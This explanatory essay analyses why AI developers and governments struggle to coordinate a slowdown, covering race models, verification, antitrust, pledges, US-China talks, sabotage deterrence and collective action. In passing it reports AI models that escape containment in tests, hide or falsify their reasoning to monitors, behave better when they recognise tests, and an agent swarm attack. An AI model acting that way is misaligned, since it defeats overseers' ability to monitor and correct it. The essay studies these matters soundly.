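Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models a race in more detail. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so more safety makes a team slower. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is the teams' *enmity*, or how much they dislike each other's success.

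If μ is large, the most skilled team usually wins anyway and gains little by cutting corners, but if μ is small, a weak team can win by taking risks. At the maximum enmity, e = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the teams settle at an equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its own safety level.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the equilibrium safety level with n teams is μ/(ne), which is 1/n here. If every team knows everyone's skill, the best team can choose a safety level no higher than its lead over the second-best, because it would lose with any more. That lead averages μ/(n + 1), or 1/(n + 1) here.

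| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's skill | Chance of disaster if everybody knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous in both columns. More surprisingly, information about rivals can also add to the danger. Skipping a precaution can decide the race when a team knows that a rival is close behind, but it improves the team's odds only slightly when nobody knows who is ahead. Lower enmity makes the race much safer. If two teams know nothing about anyone's skill and value each other's safe success half as much as their own, both choose full safety.

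The model leaves out treaties, inspectors and second chances, and it assumes that only the first AI matters. Its result on information still matters for agreements, because inspections could make rivals race harder if they reveal how close the rivals are. Revealing whether rivals are keeping their safeguards need not have that effect, so the parties have to decide carefully what inspectors may report.

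### What inspectors could check

*Verification* means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. It is easier for the physical parts of AI development than for the ideas behind it.

| What an agreement limits | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, and the number installed at known sites | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Data centres | Buildings, power use and cooling | What the chips are computing |
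| Training runs | Logs, saved checkpoints and repeats of selected parts of a run | Small runs, or runs spread over many sites |
| Research on better methods | Very little, unless staff report it | Most of it |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think frontier training may continue to require large groups of chips, which are relatively easy to monitor. But better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Suppose an agreement bans training runs on more than 100,000 chips, and progress cuts the number needed to build a given model by two-thirds each year. After four years, about 1,200 chips would be enough to build a model that originally needed 100,000, and an inspector would have far more sites to watch. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more harmless users.

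Verification helps most when violators are also punished. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone gives a payoff of 5. If inspectors catch a secret racer half the time and the other parties impose sanctions that lower its payoff by 4, racing alone gives 3 on average, which turns the game into the stag hunt. Early detection also lets the honest party resume work before it has fallen far behind. Penalties are less developed than verification. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to deter a major power, and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

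Promises that nobody can check have much less effect. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by promising to slow down and then racing, so its rival has no reason to believe the promise. A promise also reveals little in a stag hunt, where each side wants to slow down if the other does. A developer that has already decided to race would still make the same promise as an honest one, because it gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2 if its rival slows down. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed this out in 1990.

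An inspector who learns enough to confirm that a training run follows the rules may also learn how to copy it. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to confirm compliance while revealing as little else as possible. Until such methods exist, a government may refuse inspections to protect its secrets, even if it intends to keep the agreement.

### Competition law

Competition law is another obstacle for companies, because it is meant to stop rivals from jointly limiting their output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an agreement to slow AI development could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, by restricting output or slowing innovation. A separate law on joint research gives only partial protection. Companies would also have to consider trade secrets, export controls and their duties to shareholders.

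Antitrust risk can deter companies from agreeing to slow down, even if a court would eventually approve their agreement. An article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, argued that both real and perceived antitrust uncertainty discourage cooperation on safety. It described a coordinated pause as possibly the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and also as the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

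The antitrust risk depends on how a pause comes about. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four versions, all of which start when a model shows dangerous abilities in a test. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause together. In the third, they use the same auditor and all pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires them to test their models and pause. The second and third are the most exposed to antitrust claims because they rest on agreements between competitors. The fourth needs no such agreement, but a legislature must first pass the law.

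A legal exemption would help companies cooperate, but critics doubt their motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a "ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that regulation would protect large companies from new competitors that could not afford to comply. An agreement between companies could both reduce a danger and raise profits, so their wanting one does not show which purpose it serves. To judge that, outsiders would have to see what the companies did with the extra time.

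### Anthropic's pledge and Amodei's plan

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Lawfare reports that Anthropic has since offered to halt development of its most important products if its competitors verifiably do the same.

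This change makes sense in both games, because slowing down alone has the worst payoff in each. The new offer requires nothing of Anthropic unless others accept it, so it is weak evidence of how much the company would give up. It could still help in a stag hunt if several companies made the same offer and somebody could check that they kept to it. Anthropic later decided on its own to delay a model by about six weeks, but a short delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause.

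*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposes three steps to make coordination possible. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

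Amodei said evaluators were the key to verifying any commitment, and compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. But by 2026, he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

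The plan depends on who the evaluators are and who can act on their findings. The American Conservative objects that METR gets some of its funding from an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. To earn a rival's trust, an evaluator would have to seem independent to the rival as well as to its client. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects more broadly to the industry regulating itself. He agrees that a commercial race produces bad outcomes, but notes that Amodei's company was winning it.

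Other companies responded more favourably. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expressed support, and that OpenAI committed to outside evaluators too. This public support may have made each company slightly more confident in the others, but it set no limit on anyone's pace, so no company had yet given up anything a competitor could take.

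In his November essay, Amodei described another way to change the payoffs, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them to join. After hearing this from a few recruits, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If careful companies attract better staff and customers, they lose less by slowing down alone than the example assumes. This works when the talent a practice attracts is worth much more than the time and money the practice takes. It is less likely to support a long pause, during which the best researchers might leave for a company that is still training models.

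On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors could give the companies some of the information they need to trust each other. But the accord sets no penalty, so a company that thinks racing alone is worth 5 still has no reason to slow down.

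### What Washington and Beijing agreed and refused

Governments could overcome the antitrust problem within their own countries, but they face the same choice as the companies. In late September, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China took a first step by agreeing on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement after the summit also said that AI must stay under human control, according to War on the Rocks.

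Trump refused to slow down, saying the country is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States was at least a year ahead and did not want to open its technology to China. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team that knows it has a large lead can use part of it to work on safety and still win. A president who believed the country led by a year or more could justify a modest slowdown, but Trump treated the lead as something to preserve.

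China's objections concerned who would set the limits. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and exclude China from global governance. Amodei's plan does keep American export controls on chips, and Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. An agreement that slows both countries but leaves China permanently behind would be worth less to Beijing than the 4 in the example, even if Beijing feared AI as much as Washington did.

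In 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set rules for AI, while the United States rejected regulation through international bodies, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In July 2026 he called for more cooperation and open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Sharing models openly would address unequal access to AI, but it wouldn't slow development.

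The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Before the trip, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

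According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. At the summit, Trump said he opposed and would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. By then the two governments had agreed to talk, warn each other and keep humans involved in military decisions, but not to slow down or let each other inspect anything.

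The talks could still help if an AI agent in one country attacked a hospital or power station in the other, because a warning might stop the victim from mistaking the attack for an act of war. War on the Rocks describes the dialogue as a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary step that reduces secrecy and the risk of accidental conflict. Such measures often can't be verified or enforced, and governments can easily abandon them. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one such arrangement in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

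### When enemies have limited their weapons

The strongest reason to expect rivals to cooperate is that they have done so before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misunderstandings. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents at sea. They also accepted binding limits on weapons while each still regarded the other as its main enemy.

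These agreements depended partly on both sides fearing the same outcome, usually a nuclear war that neither would win. They did not require either side to trust the other's intentions. Washington and Beijing share some of that fear, since neither wants an AI system to start a war by accident. In 2024 they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They have shown less agreement about the risk of losing control of AI. Xi has said that AI must remain under human control, but Trump, while acknowledging some dangers, called it "almost completely good" at APEC.

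Another condition was that each side could detect important violations. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal because the two sides could not agree on inspections to detect them. An AI agreement could similarly limit the largest training runs and leave smaller ones alone. But better algorithms might eventually make the largest runs unnecessary, whereas underground tests could not fully replace atmospheric ones.

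The most doubtful condition is that no single violation decides the contest. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that the two sides play again after each round with probability δ, and that if either ever races, both race from then on. A side that races gains 1 in that round (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). Slowing down pays if

2δ / (1 − δ) > 1

which means δ must be above one-third. Superpowers that expected decades of rivalry could meet this condition easily, because a cheat would have faced an angry and well-armed opponent the following year. A decisive advantage would remove the later rounds, and with them the reason to cooperate. Belief in a decisive lead therefore makes agreements harder to keep even between governments that would otherwise be patient.

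AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. Negotiators could count warheads under the same treaty definition for years. War on the Rocks adds that uncertainty about AI's military uses makes great powers reluctant to accept any constraint, and that they now have little interest in arms control of any kind. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Past agreements between enemies show that distrust alone does not prevent cooperation, but AI currently only partly meets the conditions that made those agreements possible.

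### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a substitute for such agreements in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that states would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it gain a decisive advantage. If every state expected this, none would try to gain one. They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb a data centre as a last resort.

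The threat of sabotage makes racing alone less valuable. Suppose a state gains 5 if it races and succeeds, 0 if it races and is sabotaged, and 4 if it and its rival both slow down. It would do better to slow down if it thought its rival had more than a 20% chance of stopping its project. If it believed success was worth 20, that chance would have to exceed 80%. The threat is therefore weakest against governments that expect to gain the most from AI.

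States must also be able to see a rival's project and damage it. Barnett and Scher point out that this requires security strong enough to keep criminals from stealing the model but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage the project. They think large training runs make both possible for now. AI could change this by helping developers find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between countries with strong hacking forces.

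If cyberattacks stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there, and the rival might have nuclear weapons. The deterrent also depends on each government knowing which projects its rivals consider intolerable. A government that does not know this about its own project will not expect an attack and may carry on until one comes.

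Even a stable standoff would probably be temporary, because researchers would keep improving chips and algorithms until they no longer needed large, visible data centres. States might also build more dangerous systems during the standoff, because they would want AI that could defeat an enemy and resist interference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not know whether the threat of sabotage would make nuclear war more likely than an open race would. They think the threat could give governments time to negotiate, but could also make them too hostile to try.

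## What people do not know, and do not know that others know

In the games above, each developer knows what is at stake and is unsure only about what the other will do. Real decision-makers often know much less. Evidence of a danger may be available only inside a company, or everyone may have it but honestly disagree about what it means. People who do see the danger may stay quiet because each thinks hardly anyone else sees it. These problems could remain even if every company and government wanted the same thing.

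### What insiders know

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) described a dispute inside the two companies. More than two dozen sources told the news site Axios about unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. According to the sources, the models had become difficult and sometimes impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

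OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this was costly. Neither company announced a general halt. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a week before the article appeared.

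An attentive outsider could have guessed part of this. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, said they had verified it. But a correct proof does not show whether the model that helped write it follows rules.

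| What the sources said | What outsiders could already see | What remained hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models are far more capable | The Riemann proof and hundreds of other mathematical results | How well these models hack or do AI research |
| Some models hide their reasoning | OpenAI's disclosure that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | How often newer models do it |
| Many employees think release is unsafe | Resignations, and a letter with 1,386 signatures | How many employees agree |

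The last row matters most for a collective response. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, dates from July. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, guessed that the signatures represented 8–10% of all staff at frontier companies. That would put the total at roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people, of whom two dozen are about 0.2%. Worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, which would make concern look more common than it is, but fear of dismissal would make it look less common. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

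The letter's signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for regulating the pace of AI, but they did not call for a slowdown now, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026). Their signatures therefore also don't show how many people want to stop. Amodei and Pachocki both signed, so employees who signed took less risk than they would have by contradicting their bosses.

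### Three dismissals

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation carried by Hindustan Times. During the summer, staff at several AI companies had discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique of this kind. Pachocki called the report "confused", and OpenAI began looking for a leak.

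OpenAI's security team suspected the three safety researchers the company fired of passing secrets about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. The team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement from OpenAI's research leaders, who said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

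The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies leaking any. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sending it. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without giving details, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she opened one message by mistake, reported it at once, and had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier.

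Outsiders can't tell which account is true, because the evidence is in OpenAI's files and the company says it generally keeps employment matters private. But the dismissals may affect other employees in much the same way regardless. Employees who can't see the evidence don't know which conversation with an outside evaluator would get them fired. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman later that month to protect whistleblowers.

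Companies have real reasons for secrecy. Publishing a better model design would help rivals and thieves, and could speed up the race that critics of secrecy want to slow. Outside evaluators are a compromise because they can inspect a company's work without publishing everything, but they still see only part of it. Anthropic gives METR staff access much like an employee's but advises its own staff not to share model architectures with them, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings from its pilot review. A new White House body on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

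Full disclosure would not be enough, because nobody knows some of what people need to know. If models recognise tests and behave better in them, even the company does not know how they behave otherwise. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) cites a September warning from the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam that models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not.

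### Acting on weak evidence or waiting for better

When nobody has the facts yet, governments face the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe: they can act early on weak evidence, or wait and perhaps be too late. A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, H the harm if nobody prevents it, and c the cost of a measure that would prevent it. Suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether the danger is real, but that there is a probability w that acting no longer works by then. Acting now costs c. Waiting costs nothing if the danger isn't real. If it is, waiting costs H when the year's delay was fatal and c when it was not, so the expected cost of waiting is

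p × (wH + (1 − w)c)

In one example, a measure that costs 10 would prevent a harm of 100, and w is the chance that waiting a year would leave it too late to act. Someone who thinks the danger is 50% likely should act now if w is above 11%. If they think it is 20% likely, acting now is better only if w is above 44%. So even someone who sees a one-in-five chance of disaster can reasonably favour waiting if they expect to have time to act afterwards. The example is generous to waiting because it assumes that a year will reveal whether the danger is real, which it may not.

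Experts disagree about p by far more than this. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other questions, gave 0.12%. With the numbers above, the sceptics would not pay for the measure, however large w was.

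The two groups then spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments, and neither moved much. They also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants estimated that learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years, for which the sceptics put the chance of a severe bad outcome at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%, so much of the dispute was about speed. The study predates the break-ins of 2026, and the same people may give different numbers today, but it is evidence that more facts and more talk do not quickly produce agreement.

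Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but that they could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply only by 2116. The two questions are close to equivalent, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Politicians who want to act now and those who want to wait can therefore both quote the same survey accurately to support their position.

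People inside the companies disagree nearly as much. Amodei said last year there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Balesni puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. These figures describe different outcomes, and nobody calculated either from data.

### How one person can stop a crowd

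Even if nearly everyone at a company privately wants it to slow down, they may do nothing. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must join an action before that person will.

Suppose each of 100 people will speak out only after a certain number of others have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks out first, which prompts the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still speak out, but nobody would follow, and the protest would end with one participant.

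Let N(k) be the number of people whose threshold is k or lower. The crowd grows until it reaches a size k at which N(k) = k. In the first group, N(k) is k + 1 until everyone has joined. In the second, N(1) is 1, so the crowd stops at one person, even though the average threshold is only 49.51, compared with 49.50 in the first group. An observer who saw a single protester would conclude that the second group was content, when its members are almost as willing to protest as those of the first.

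Real staff don't follow such a neat order, and they care more about some colleagues than others. But the model shows how the dismissals at OpenAI could prevent a protest just by raising the thresholds of the few people who would have joined second or third, even if most of the staff were not frightened.

In Granovetter's model, people can watch one another join. When everyone has to move at once, or when going first is too risky, they need *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. For example, suppose Ana and Ben, safety managers at rival companies, are each willing to call for a pause if the other does so on the same day. Each has privately heard that the other is worried, but Ana doesn't know whether Ben has heard that she is. If he hasn't, he will stay silent and she will be calling for a pause alone. She can write to him,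 but Ben can't be sure she knows that he read the message. If he replies, she can't be sure he knows that she read the reply.

If the two meet and say it aloud, the doubts all disappear at once, because each sees the other hear it. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that ceremonies and widely watched broadcasts get much of their force this way. In practice people act without complete common knowledge, but a hundred private conversations can still achieve less than one public meeting. After the November report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. A televised hearing might tell the staff little they hadn't already heard from colleagues, but each of them would know that the others had heard it too.

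### Hidden preferences

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran added a reason why nobody can see the thresholds in advance. People often misstate what they want because they would be penalized for being honest. Kuran calls this *preference falsification*. People weigh the discomfort of pretending against the penalty for speaking honestly, and that penalty falls as more people speak. A society can therefore look stable for years until a small event prompts a few people to speak openly, which makes it safer for the next few.

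Kuran's main case is the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989. When pollsters later asked East Germans whether they had expected such a revolution a year before it happened, 76% said it had completely surprised them and only 5% said yes. These people had made the revolution or lived among those who did, but each knew only their own discontent and not how many others shared it.

Something similar may have happened at AI companies this September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that executives and senior researchers spoke mildly to the press but told him privately that they were afraid. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, responded publicly that "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon gave up his shares by leaving two months before he would have received any. Within days his post had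 over 115 million views, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Amodei published his call to pace the frontier four days after the resignation, and Altman agreed with it.

That sequence fits Kuran's account, but a simpler explanation is that new facts changed people's minds. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had come out two weeks before, and Coxon himself described it as a shock. The general weakness of Kuran's theory is that hidden preferences are hard to observe, so silence can be read as suppressed opposition and protest as opposition that already existed. Repeated anonymous surveys of staff, compared with what the same staff say under their own names, could help tell the two explanations apart.

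Public concern about AI is now plainly visible. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the November midterm elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The question combined two subjects, so some of these voters may have been angry about data centres' electricity use rather than worried about loss of control. Politicians seem to have shifted anyway. Anthropic's draft bill in October would have overridden some state laws on AI, whereas none of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Politicians who agree that there is a problem are still some way from agreeing on one bill, and Trump continues to resist anything that might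 slow the industry.

### Whether AI could disrupt coordination

So far AI has only been something people need to coordinate about. It could also interfere with that coordination by persuading people, impersonating them, or giving them advice they come to rely on.

The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a June preprint from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The experts could choose their issues, research them beforehand and practise live for hours, with cash bonuses of £1,000 at stake. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. In the last experiment, AI was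 more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from producing far more information in a given time than a person can type. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, coached experts could tie with it. This is evidence against the idea that AI has found some irresistible form of words. It also suggests that the danger lies in the volume of claims, which makes them hard to check. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues with almost 77,000 participants, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

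Neither study shows that AI could break up a movement. The 2026 experiments tested only written conversations, which favor a fast writer and prevent a canvasser from using voice and facial expressions. Persuading someone to donate to a well-known charity is also easier than persuading an engineer to betray colleagues she sees every day, who would be talking to her too. In politics, several sides would have the same tools. Small effects may still matter, however. In Granovetter's example, an AI could stop the crowd by making one person slightly more hesitant, although it would have to know which person.

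Even before today's AI models existed, impersonation made it hard to tell how many people had really joined a cause. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its internet rules and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted over 7 million using simple software. Those comments were easy to recognise as copies once somebody looked, but a current model could write each one differently and answer questions about it afterwards.

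Suspicion that some supporters are fake can keep people from acting together, even when all the supporters are real. Suppose someone will join a protest once 100 others have, and she sees 150 names. If she suspects that half are invented, she expects only 75 real people and stays at home. Organisers can check identities, but this gives them a list of names that an employer or government might want, and people who fear punishment may prefer not to be on it.

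If many officials consult the same few AI models, they may all make the same mistake at the same time, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 2002 that people who want to act alike give a public signal more weight than its accuracy deserves, because they expect everyone else to follow it. Answers from an AI system that everybody consults would be such a signal. Correct answers about a danger could help people coordinate quickly, but wrong or manipulated ones would spread just as fast. A company selling the system has the strongest interest in its answers when the question is whether to restrict AI.

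The same abilities can help people agree. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that reads the opinions of a small group and drafts a statement that its members might all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on more than 5,000 people in Britain in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. They discussed ordinary political questions and nobody had to give anything up, so the result is weak evidence that the system would help rivals with a great deal to lose.

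People could overcome some of these obstacles without advanced AI. In Granovetter's second group, 99 people stay silent although each would join if enough others did. All 100 could give their names to someone they trust, who would publish the list only if everyone signed. Publication would meet everyone's threshold at once, so nobody would have to go second. An AI system could run such a scheme for thousands of people and keep the names secret even from the organisers, but people would sign only if they believed it was not reporting to their employer.

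## Deterrence by withdrawal: when refusing to work or cooperate stops someone

People who have found out that they agree still need a way to make a company or government listen. One way is *deterrence by withdrawal*, which means preventing an act by threatening to stop the work or cooperation the actor depends on. Workers can stop working, customers can stop buying, and officials or soldiers can stop following orders.

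Protest differs from withdrawal in that the work continues. Engineers who sign an open letter still go back to their desks, though the letter may show how many of them might walk out later. Sabotage destroys something, so an engineer who has wrecked a data centre has less to offer in return for a concession than one who has only refused to run it and can start it again tomorrow. Withdrawal can also defeat an act that has already begun, as when railway workers refuse to move an invading army's supplies, but by then deterrence has failed. Threats to withdraw are hard to study because when one works, there is no strike to observe.

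### When the threat works

Let G be what the actor expects to gain from the act, L the loss that a withdrawal would cause it, and p its estimate of the chance that people would withdraw if it went ahead. The threat deters if

p × L > G

All three numbers are the actor's own estimates. A workforce that would certainly walk out deters nobody if the employer thinks it is bluffing. The loss depends on how much stops and for how long:

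L = v × m

Here v is the value of what stops each month, and m is the number of months until replacements arrive.

Suppose a company expects to gain $60 million by selling a product that its engineers consider unsafe, and the engineers threaten to walk out. A walkout would cost the company $20 million a month for the six months it would take to replace them, or $120 million in total. The threat therefore works if the company thinks a walkout is more than 50% likely. The table varies how easily the company could replace the engineers.

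| Work that others can take over at once | Months until replacements arrive | Loss | Chance of a walkout needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | $240 million | Over 25% |
| None | 6 | $120 million | Over 50% |
| A quarter | 6 | $90 million | Over 67% |
| Half | 6 | $60 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| None | 3 | $60 million | Even certainty is not enough |

Once the loss is no larger than the gain, the company will go ahead even if it is sure that every engineer will leave. The table also assumes that all the replacements arrive on the last day. If they arrived evenly over the six months, the loss would be half as large, and the original threat would fail.

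People have more leverage if the act itself needs their work. If a walkout would also prevent the launch, the company would miss out on the $60 million gain as well as losing the $120 million. It would then hold back if it thought a walkout more than one-third likely, because the expected loss, p × L, has to exceed only the expected gain, (1 − p) × G. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd have this kind of leverage. But if their refusal would do the ruler no further harm, he may as well give the order and see whether they obey.

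Threats of this kind rarely deter a company that expects a very large gain. If the company expected to make $1 billion, it would go ahead even if it knew that a year-long walkout would follow. The threat is therefore weaker against a company that believes it can gain a decisive lead, just as the threat of sabotage is weaker against a state that believes the same.

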